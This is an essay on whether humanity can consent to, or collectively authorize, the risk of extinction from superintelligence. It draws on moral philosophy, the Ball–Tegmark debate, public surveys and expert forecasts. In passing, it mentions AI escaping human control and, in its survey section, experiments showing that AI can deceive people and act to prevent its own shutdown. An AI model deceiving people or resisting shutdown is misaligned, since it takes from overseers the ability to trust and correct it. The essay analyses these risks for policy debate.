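# The impossibility objection to democratic authorization of AI risk

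## The demand for public consent and the objection that it cannot be met

Several AI companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many researchers think that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, and some critics conclude that nobody may run that risk without humanity's agreement. Their opponents raise the impossibility objection, which holds that humanity can never give this agreement, because ordinary people lack the expertise and governments cannot act together, and that a demand nobody can meet has no force. The critics usually answer with the restraint reply, which holds that if people cannot consent to a risk, nobody may impose it on them.

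Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, illustrates the critics' case with a story in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline, of course. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. The driver asked the passengers, but Häggström writes that Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

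Häggström admits that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, a new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. He thinks these differences give Altman a heavier duty of restraint. The number of lives does seem to support this, but the missing probability supports it less clearly, since an unknown risk might be negligible. Häggström responds by putting the burden of proof on the developers, and he judges the current risk to be in the double-digit percentages. OpenAI released GPT-5 within days of his essay and no catastrophe followed, but a driver who lands the jump has still risked the passengers' lives, so the outcome does not show that the release was free of risk.

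Getting the public's permission once would not be enough either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of AI, which he calls their Faust parameter. His own is 2%. Häggström points out that someone who accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next one, and for every competitor's. If each release carried that risk, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases.

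Readers of the taxi story can overlook how easy it is to ask three passengers for consent. They all understand what a crash is, any of them can refuse, and the driver hears the answer at once. None of this is true of asking eight billion people about a technology that its makers only partly understand.

### Who makes the demand, and for what

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who now leads a nonprofit on humane technology, states the demand bluntly. In a podcast remark that the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quotes in the South African Daily Maverick, he objects that six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". He adds that the heads of the leading labs believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and that they never asked the rest of us. The 20% is Harris's account of what they say in conversation. Their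 public statements are vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could fall short of extinction. Sidley wants to put the matter to a vote but admits he has no idea what the ballot paper should ask.

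Altman himself has sympathized with this complaint. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes an old remark in which he talked about letting people elect representatives to a governance board because, in their place, he would want to know why a few insiders "get to decide what happens to me".

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal ask the more basic question of whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive function, at all. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), they complain that public debate has dealt only with guardrails, when the people should first give or refuse a "greenlight". (The cover is dated March 2023, though the essay refers to 2023 as already over.) They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company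 that invites the public to comment on its model's behaviour still sets the agenda and decides where comments are welcome, and with tens of billions of dollars invested, they expect the investors' interest to win. Their case does not depend on the risk of extinction, because they think even an AGI that stayed under control would tempt societies to hand over governing until little democracy remained.

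The best-known version of this demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, and the institute's website later showed 134,015.

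Both conditions must hold before the prohibition ends. Public support for superintelligence would not be enough unless scientists also agreed, so the signatories ask for more than democracy would. But they ask for less than consent from the public, because "buy-in" is a loose word and they name no vote, threshold or body that would declare the condition satisfied. It is also unclear whose public counts. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the institute, quotes its director Anthony Aguirre as saying that nobody building these systems had asked humanity, and that "We did", though its poll was of Americans. In that poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

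### Consent, authorization and accountability

In these complaints, "consent" can mean several different things. A person consents to something by agreeing to it while informed and free to refuse. A group authorizes something by permitting it through a procedure its members have reason to accept, such as a vote, legislation or a treaty. That permission holds even for members who voted against it. A veto is the power of one person or state to stop a project by refusing.

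People who protest that nobody asked them may therefore want every person to agree, as in the taxi example. That would give each of eight billion people a veto, and Häggström himself drops the idea because hardly any project that affects many people could go ahead under such a rule. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", meaning elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters know the subject. This is a demand for authorization by a collective procedure. Lazar and Pascal's greenlight is also authorization of this kind, and so, more loosely, is the signatories' buy-in.

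Others would be satisfied with accountability after the fact, under which a developer needs no permission but answers in court, or at the next election, for the harm done. Most products are handled this way, but this approach only works if people survive to hold the developer accountable.

The impossibility objection is almost trivially correct if public consent means agreement by every person, but few serious critics ask for that. The more interesting claim is that collective authorization cannot be achieved either.

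### The objection step by step

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody may expose humanity to a risk of extinction from AI without humanity's authorization.
2. Publics cannot judge that risk, so nothing they say about it amounts to an informed decision.
3. States cannot coordinate, so no decision, however well informed, would hold everywhere.
4. A demand that nobody can meet does not bind anybody.
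5. Developers may therefore go ahead without authorization.

The claims about publics and about states are empirical, and surveys, experiments and the record of past treaties bear on them. The claims that authorization is needed and that an unmeetable demand does not bind are moral. The second applies the principle that ought implies can, meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The claim about publics also depends on how much a person must know before their decision counts, which is a moral question. Almost nobody could meet a standard that required assessing a lab's safety tests, but most adults could meet one that required only understanding that the technology might kill everyone and that experts disagree about the odds.

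Public ignorance and disunity among states would also undermine the decision in different ways. If the public is ignorant, its answer is worthless whether it says yes or no. If states cannot coordinate, the public can still give a well-informed yes, but a no has no effect. Danish voters, for example, could reject superintelligence and still be killed by one that a company built in California. Because consent requires the freedom to refuse, the lack of an effective no undermines the yes as well.

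The objection has two apparent weaknesses, even before considering the evidence. First, it requires that the demand for consent cannot be met, but its proponents often show only that it will not be met. If Washington and Beijing could reach an agreement but prefer to race, the principle that ought implies can excuses neither of them. Second, its conclusion goes further than its premises support, because a developer with no duty to ask for consent may still have a duty not to endanger people. The restraint reply starts from this possibility.

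Few if any authors argue all five steps in one place. The requirement of authorization comes from the critics, and their opponents either accept it for the sake of argument or reject it. The view that states cannot coordinate has the most open support, in the form of the race argument that holding back is pointless because a rival will build the technology anyway. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), a libertarian case against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new AI data centres, argues that a halt would hand geopolitical rivals a dangerous advantage. Randan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safeguards among American conservatives, told Liron Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that Republicans often tell her China will build the technology if America does not. In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*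 (2025), Harris describes lab leaders who reason the same way about one another, believing that whoever holds back will live under a rival with worse values.

People more often assume that publics cannot judge than argue for it. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* finds this assumption in recent forecasting essays, one of which treats the public at best as an audience to mobilize behind a plan made in Brussels and corporate boardrooms. Häggström, from the other side, partly agrees, since the informed electorate he wants does not currently exist. But the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, whom thezvi quotes, remembers hearing at the company that it had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would get angry and not let AGI be built. Staff who talked like that thought the public could refuse, and this worried them.

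The closest thing to a plain statement of the claim that an unmeetable demand is not binding is an anonymous comment under Mowshowitz's post. The commenter asks whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, ever met the Statement's two conditions, and concludes that they are an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The comment alleges bad faith but does not defend the step from "no technology has passed this test" to "AI need not pass it".

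### The dispute between Ball and Tegmark

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was the Statement's most persistent opponent. According to thezvi, his first reaction was that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought child labour was a much easier case. He conceded that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition "until proven safe" because he could not see how the research that might satisfy it would proceed under the ban.

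In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast, the two men debated a ban on superintelligence. Ball's main doubt was legal. A ban needs a statutory definition, and any definition he could imagine would also cover systems worth having. His example was an AI that has solved the open problems of mathematics, speeds up science, including AI research, and reasons about law better than any lawyer. He expects such a system by about 2030 and does not expect it to be dangerous. He feared that legislators would in practice forbid whichever model came two versions after the current one. He also argued that testing whether superintelligence is safe means building a good part of it, so some licensed group would have to do that, with the dangers of a monopoly. He doubted the international cooperation that all of this would require.

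The institute's wording gives Ball's legal point some support. The paragraph introducing the Statement describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks". Ball's imagined mathematician-lawyer might well meet the second description but not the first.

Tegmark replied that a law needs no definition of superintelligence. He said governments could treat AI like drugs or reactors, naming the harms that society will not accept and requiring the company to convince independent experts that its system stays below the limit. He cited thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that deformed unborn children, but wrongly placed over a hundred thousand victims in the United States. Most of the roughly ten thousand victims were born elsewhere, and the American drug regulator had refused to approve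 the drug, which supports his argument better than his own version does. Ball answered that aviation regulators certify parts against known standards and do not ask anyone to prove that a plane will never crash. He said that a technology as general as AI has no such list of parts, and he expected threatened industries to use a broad licensing body to block useful changes.

A third way to avoid the problem of definition is to regulate the computing power used to train models. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations). Inspectors can check compliance by tracking specialized chips. But several existing models already exceed the limit, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of about four, so Ball's fear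 that a workable rule would catch ordinary systems applies here too. The proposal's backers accept this consequence, and they admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Ball does not need the impossibility objection, because he rejects its first step. He thinks a company may develop and release a new technology as long as it avoids gross negligence and reckless disregard, and that it must pay for any damage. When Ball said this, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball agreed that liability does not help in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for preventive policy. But he did not accept that extinction is likely enough to build a regime around, because nobody had shown him the mechanism by which it would happen. Ball and Tegmark seem to disagree more about that likelihood than about how to draft statutes.

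Tegmark's scheme also falls short of the public consent his own side demands. Independent experts would decide whether a system is a net benefit "for the American people", which could satisfy the Statement's demand for scientific consensus. But the public would not make any decision itself, and the test would not count effects on people outside America.

### Samuel's three objections

The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) responds to three arguments against asking the public in *Objection 1*, a section of her Vox piece that a blog reposted under that heading. One argument is that people have already consented by using AI, since ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months. She replies that consent must be informed and free, that many people use such tools for fear of falling behind at work, and that using a chatbot does not imply consent to a project to surpass humans across the board.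 Defenders of the companies cannot consistently argue both that the public has already consented and that its consent is impossible to obtain.

Another objection is that the public knows too little to decide, an argument that comes with a dubious Henry Ford line about customers who would have asked for faster horses. Samuel replies that earlier inventors had no practical way to consult everybody, and that the printing press did not threaten to wipe out humanity. For the few technologies that did, governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. She wants voters to set the direction, such as whether some kinds of AI should exist at all, and not to settle technical details. This division is sensible, but it is in tension with her answer about ChatGPT users, whose agreement she discounts partly because they are uninformed. It also leaves out the hardest question, which is whether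 the risk of extinction is nearer 0.1% or 20%. Voters have no special insight into this factual question, yet the direction a reasonable person would choose depends heavily on the answer.

Finally, she rejects the claim that nobody can halt innovation. Scientists agreed to suspend certain experiments on recombinant DNA around the Asilomar conference of 1975, nobody is cloning humans, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from stationing nuclear weapons in space. These cases refute the general claim, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that rivals cannot stop when each expects to gain a decisive advantage. No government expected such an advantage from human cloning, for example. The treaty comes closest to a counterexample because the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they signed it, though neither gave up much by keeping its warheads out of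 orbit.

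## Philosophical argument: what it would mean for everyone to consent to a shared risk

When a surgeon asks a patient to accept a 1% chance of dying on the operating table, the patient's answer decides only her own treatment. If she refuses, the surgeon can still operate on others who accept the risk. A project that risks human extinction can't limit that risk to the people who want its benefits. If one person's refusal is binding, it stops the project for everyone, and if it isn't, she bears a risk that she refused.

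The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes what would happen if anyone exposed to a risk could veto it. You could forbid me to drive in your town because my driving slightly raises your chance of being run over, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke is bad for my lungs. Everyone would block everyone else, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". An extinction risk falls on everyone on Earth, so under this rule any one person could veto it.

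### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each of n people agrees with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that all of them agree is q<sup>n</sup>. If q is 99.9%, a group of 1,000 will be unanimous about 37% of the time. If each of eight billion people has only a one in 100 million chance of refusing, we should expect about 80 refusals, and the chance of none is about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup>. For unanimity to be as likely as not, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below one in 11 billion.

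People persuade one another, so their opinions are not independent, and unanimity is more likely than the formula implies. But one person who firmly refuses is enough to prevent it, and there are already many. More than 130,000 people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which amounts to refusing under present conditions. About two billion people are under fifteen, and someone would have to answer on their behalf.

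A universal veto also creates a problem for critics of AI companies. A woman with an incurable disease may hope that advanced AI will find a treatment in time, and refuse to accept a delay. If anyone can block an option that puts them in danger, she can block a pause in AI development, and someone who fears AI can block the development itself. Hansson argues more generally that actual consent is little help when every option carries some risk and all parties insist on their right to avoid it.

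The neighbour might reply that the disease threatens her, and that people who decline to build something do not expose her to anything. This is plausible if the developers stop on their own. It is less clear if a government forbids them to continue, since the government is then blocking her chance of a cure. Many people will still see a difference between endangering someone and preventing a third party from rescuing her. But the veto does not explain that difference. It needs a separate theory of which acts require permission.

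### Which risks need permission

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people have strong rights against harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how slight a probability of harm must be before imposing it stops violating those rights, and admitted that he had failed to find a theory that answers this. Multiplying the probability by the size of the harm and setting a limit on the result doesn't solve the problem. In the tradition he was defending, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so no harm is too small to count. This leaves no principled place to put the limit above zero, and a limit of zero would forbid driving.

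Extinction makes his question harder because the same risk can look trivial or enormous depending on how we count it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives each person roughly the same risk of death as a 250-mile car journey. Häggström points out that it also means 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms leads to notorious paradoxes. A risk of 10<sup>-30</sup> would not bother him at all. He doesn't need to set a threshold between these figures because he thinks the present risk is far above any reasonable one.

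Judith Jarvis Thomson responded to the problem by denying that rights are absolute. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, illustrates her view with a medicine cabinet. If you are away and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, although you have a right that I don't, and I then owe you compensation. If you needed the same dose to survive, I would have to leave it alone. Whether I may infringe a right depends on how much good it would do and how much it would harm the person who holds the right.

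Thomson doubted that people have any right against risk as such. She imagined turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, killing her neighbour. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. McCarthy thinks we do have a right not to have risks imposed on us, and that Thomson's own account of rights shows why this need not paralyse society. The good needed to override the right grows with the risk. A Sunday drive needs almost no justification. Speeding is normally unjustified, unless the driver is taking a critically injured passenger to hospital. McCarthy thinks no benefit normally justifies something like a high dose of radiation.

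On this sliding scale, a developer could probably justify a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by pointing to new medicines, without asking anyone. A risk of 10% or more, which is Häggström's estimate, is comparable to firing a revolver with one bullet in six chambers (17%) at every person alive. So the claim that nobody may expose humanity to a risk of extinction without its permission is convincing for large risks but doubtful for very small ones, and the parties disagree about which of these we face.

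The scale does not depend on how things turn out. Smith, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, discusses "pure" risks, which happen to harm nobody. It can be legitimate to punish someone for imposing a serious pure risk, although it is surprisingly hard to say which of the victim's rights he infringed. The right that McCarthy defends is one answer.

### Paying people instead of asking them

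Nozick also considered a situation close to the one the impossibility objection describes, in which someone wants to do something that will or might harm others but cannot get their agreement beforehand. The victim may be out of reach, or nobody may know who it will be. He thought that in some of these cases it is permissible to go ahead and pay compensation afterwards.

But he attached conditions that make this a poor precedent for AI developers. He wrote that any act we may do on these terms will be one for which prior consent is impossible or very costly, "but not vice versa", so the impossibility of consent does not by itself give permission. He excluded acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated, and he noted that some injuries cannot be compensated at all. He also said that whatever prevents agreement must be something other than the victim's refusal. This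 last condition seems to be the main difficulty for AI developers, because most of the eight billion people could be reached with enough effort, and unanimity fails because some of them would say no.

 

Nozick saw three ways to treat a risky act. A society can prohibit it, allow it if the person responsible compensates those who are actually harmed, or allow it if he compensates everyone who is exposed. Extinction rules out compensating the victims afterwards. Nozick noticed that even small-scale risks of death raise this problem, and suggested that people could sell a company the right to collect the compensation due if someone kills them, and spend the money while they are alive. This works for car accidents, but no company would buy a right to compensation for extinction, because neither the company nor anyone who owed it money would exist when the payment fell due.

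That leaves paying everyone in advance. American regulators value a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death at very roughly $10 per person. At that price, a developer could compensate all of humanity for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction with $80 billion. A 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion, about seven times annual world output. The estimate is crude, since people in poor countries might accept less money and most people would want disproportionately more for a 1% chance of dying than for a tiny one. Still, it suggests that the option Nozick considered fairest is conceivable for very small risks but unaffordable for the ones that worry the critics. Even full payment would not amount to consent, because some people would rather refuse the deal.

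### Exchanging risks fairly

Nozick thought such payments would be too cumbersome in everyday life, and he discussed a simpler scheme proposed by the legal philosopher Charles Fried. Under this scheme, people would let one another impose "normal" risks of death in exchange for the freedom to do the same. Nozick objected that children who die from these risks never get a comparable benefit.

Hansson builds his own proposal on the same idea of exchange. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. He first considers allowing any risk that a greater benefit outweighs, but this lets a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people elsewhere. Requiring that the benefit go to the exposed person would stop nearly all technology, since I do not benefit, for example, when strangers drive. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article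 that cites his work, calls these the collectivist and individualist principles and concludes that the second allows minorities to prevent social progress.

Hansson then allows people to exchange risks, so that I accept the risk from your car because you accept the risk from mine. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. I might accept the risk from a nearby factory that makes your goods, while someone else accepts the risk from the factory that makes mine. Such exchanges could still leave a class of workers bearing most of the danger for very little benefit, so his final version allows a person to be put at risk only within a fair system of sharing risks that leaves her better off.

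Hansson's rule does not require anyone's agreement, but it does require the developer to explain why each person should be exposed to the risk, whether she is a nurse in Manila or a farmer in Malawi. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the total benefits exceed the total risks.

Extinction risk from AI fits the rule badly. A few thousand people at a few companies impose the risk, and the nurse has nothing comparable to impose on them. She might get cheap medicine and a higher income, which would be to her advantage, but whether her share is equitable depends on taxes and ownership that nobody has settled. A system of exchanging risks also works because there are many exchanges, and the gains and losses roughly even out over a lifetime. Hansson notes in his discussion of expected utility that some disasters, such as nuclear war, are too large to even out in this way, however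 many decisions we combine. Extinction would end the system itself, so no later gains could make up for it.

### Votes and representatives

A vote is the most obvious substitute for unanimous consent. Aaronson's Faust parameter is the highest extinction risk that a person would accept. Suppose five people have parameters of 0, 0.01%, 1%, 2% and 10%. A simple majority would approve any risk up to 1%, a hundred times more than one of the losing voters would accept. If four out of five must agree, the limit drops to 0.01%, and unanimity allows only a risk of zero. A supermajority therefore protects cautious people better than a simple majority does, but the people it outvotes still have not consented.

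Democracies normally justify binding the minority on the grounds that everyone had an equal say and the losers can try again at the next election. A later vote can undo a decision to wait, but not a decision to build something that kills everyone. This is a good reason to require a larger majority for going ahead than for waiting, though not a conclusive one, because waiting is irreversible for people who die in the meantime.

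Representatives solve some of the practical problems. Legislators have time to study the evidence, and they already make decisions on behalf of children. Their authority comes from the people they represent, however, so the United States Congress can authorize a risk for Americans but not for Danes. A treaty between governments would come closer to everyone's consent, although some of those governments would be unelected.

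Representation can also be a very weak form of permission. Hansson mentions that the Pentagon assigned secret numerical values to an accidental nuclear strike and to a failure to answer a nuclear attack, and used them in designing its command systems. Elected governments were responsible for those systems, but voters could hardly have approved numbers they had never seen. A defender of the AI companies could say, roughly correctly, that the public has never been asked about risks of this size, but this seems at least as much a criticism of nuclear policy as a defence of AI policy.

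### What people would agree to

Philosophers in the social contract tradition often ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions instead of what they have agreed to. In his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson compares the two best-known versions, which both imagine people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible, since they have no idea how likely they are to end up in each position. John Harsanyi assumed they have an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

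The two rules give different answers about a gamble with extinction. Rawls's rule seems to forbid it, because the worst outcome is that everybody dies. But if humanity could also die out without AI, for example in a nuclear war, the worst outcome is the same either way and the rule doesn't favor either option. Under Harsanyi's rule, the answer depends on the probability of extinction and the value of each outcome. Suppose life as it is now has a value of 1, extinction a value of 0 and life after a successful transition to AI a value of V. If staying as we are is safe, the gamble is worth taking whenever the probability of extinction is below 1 − 1/V. A future that is 10% better would justify a risk of up to 9%, and one that is twice as good would justify a risk of up to 50%, which few people would accept.

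Ignorance of one's position also matters much less here than in a debate about wages or taxes, because if the AI kills everyone, it makes no difference who was rich. The choice depends almost entirely on how much risk a person is willing to take, and real people disagree about that. Hansson observes that if everyone in the thought experiment agrees because they all apply the same decision rule, the rule has solved the problem and the contract has added nothing. A developer could also work through the whole argument alone, so it cannot answer the complaint that nobody asked the people at risk.

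Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon use a different test. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We compare people's objections one at a time, and many small objections do not add up to a large one. We can make this comparison before or after we know who will be hurt. James Lenman, in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), and Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), make it beforehand, looking at each person's prospects.

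Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another has a 99.9% chance of protecting each child completely and otherwise does nothing. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick favours it, although about a thousand children will die. Someone who compares the children's complaints once the outcome is known will favour the first, because a dead child has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

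This disagreement largely disappears for extinction. Vaccine failures are independent, so each child is probably safe even though some will almost certainly die. With an AI that kills everyone, the chance that somebody dies is the same as each person's chance of dying. The question is then whether we can justify that chance to the person with the strongest objection.

The strongest objection may come from someone who wants to go ahead. Suppose going ahead carries a 1% risk of extinction and gives a dying patient a 10% chance of a cure. Compared one at a time, the patient's objection to stopping is stronger than a healthy person's objection to continuing, and eight billion healthy people cannot combine theirs. The gamble could then pass Scanlon's test. At a 20% risk, the healthy person's objection is stronger. A contractualist could avoid accepting the 1% gamble by giving more weight to dangers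 we impose than to dangers we fail to remove, or by pointing to a slower path that keeps some hope for the patient at a lower risk. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths has to justify that view on grounds outside the test.

### What Häggström gives up and what he keeps

Häggström drops the demand for everyone's agreement. He compares AI to climate engineering and cites Hansson's view that any rule that gives individuals less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström still requires a collective decision, partly for a reason unrelated to extinction. Even if all goes well, he expects AI to wreak havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society, and it seems to him unjust to do this to people without a clear democratic decision.

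A country could hold the kind of informed election on AI risk he asks for. But he gives no voting threshold, and he does not say how an election in one country could authorize a risk to people in another, though he wants binding international agreements to follow regulation in the United States. Elections happen every few years and cover many issues, while companies release new models every few months, so voters would have to approve a general policy and a limit on the total risk.

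The impossibility objection is right that getting consent from every individual is impossible. Even if all eight billion people were perfectly informed, they would still disagree. But this doesn't rule out collective authorization, which was designed for people who disagree. Whether publics can learn enough and whether states can act together are factual questions, and the impossibility of unanimity doesn't settle them. Accountability after the fact is possible for most harms that AI might cause, but it is useless against extinction for the reason that Tegmark gave Ball.

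Critics who stop requiring everyone's consent and ask only for democratic authorization can no longer say that it is always wrong to expose people to a risk they have refused, because a majority that votes to accept a risk imposes it on the minority. Häggström gives up the individual veto on the grounds that it would have halted the technological progress that has made humanity rich. AI companies also appeal to benefits, so the difference between their position and the critics' has to lie in who weighs the benefits against the risk and whether the people exposed to it have a say.

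## Surveys and forecasting records: what the public and the experts know

People who say that the public cannot judge the risk from AI usually assume that somebody else can. If nobody can, public ignorance is no reason to leave the decision to the companies. Pollsters have recently begun to test what the public knows about AI, and specialists have recorded predictions in forecasting tournaments, so there is evidence about both groups.

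### What the public knows about AI

Most polls about AI measure what people want. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research also asked 2,301 American adults how it works, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the answers. While 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, only 39% knew that chatbots learn to write from huge amounts of text, and a third thought programmers had written rules for them. Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 6% thought a person writes each reply. Regular users did no better than anyone else.

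The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before replying. The belief that AI follows written rules matters more for a decision about extinction, because someone who holds it will find it hard to see how a system could do something its makers never intended, which is the main worry about superintelligence. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar belief in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. About 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed.

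On other points their respondents were better informed. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. A habit of agreeing with pollsters cannot explain both results, because it would have led respondents to accept the second statement too. Yet only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that an AI is hallucinating. In the August poll, 51% picked the right meaning of that word, and Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. It seems more likely that many of them knew this but didn't know the term.

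How much people say they have heard about AI is even weaker evidence of what they know. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *What do Americans think AI is?*, and 48% said they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. About one in ten thought first of robots or science fiction when asked what technology AI brings to mind.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette poll published by the Future of Life Institute, includes the knowledge test most closely related to risk. The firm asked 2,000 American adults 16 questions about what AI can already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Low scorers were also less worried, with 48% saying that possible human extinction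 was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers.

If that pattern is real, better information would make the public less willing to accept the risk. But the publisher campaigns against superintelligence, and the firm does not explain how it decided which answers were correct. People who follow warnings about AI are also more likely to know about experiments on deception and shutdown, so the test may partly measure how many warnings they have read. Support for unrestricted development was higher among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, at about 46%, than among people who scored low on the test, at 39%. It was 52% among people who work in AI, though a sample of 2,000 cannot include many of them.

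These surveys covered only Americans, and none asked whether people understand the arguments about extinction. They show that most people lack knowledge that an engineer would call basic. People may learn quickly when given time and evidence, which deliberation experiments test.

### How far the experts disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that 169 forecasters took part over four months, with incentives to predict accurately and to persuade one another. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests about world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster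 gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Individual answers differed much more. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%.

The groups argued for four months but barely narrowed the gap between them. In 2023 the institute tried again with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. But the sceptics gave about a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, not far from the worried group's 40%, so much of the dispute was about timing.

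In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading venues. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 5%. When the question mentioned humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but others in the same survey put the full automation of every occupation at 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Even experts in training neural networks don't seem to have stable views about where the technology leads.

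The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in the panel's forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts. In the usual decomposition, the total variance is the average of the variances of the individual experts' forecasts plus the variance of their means. The two parts were roughly equal, so the answer a citizen gets from one expert depends about as much on which expert she picks as on that expert's own uncertainty.

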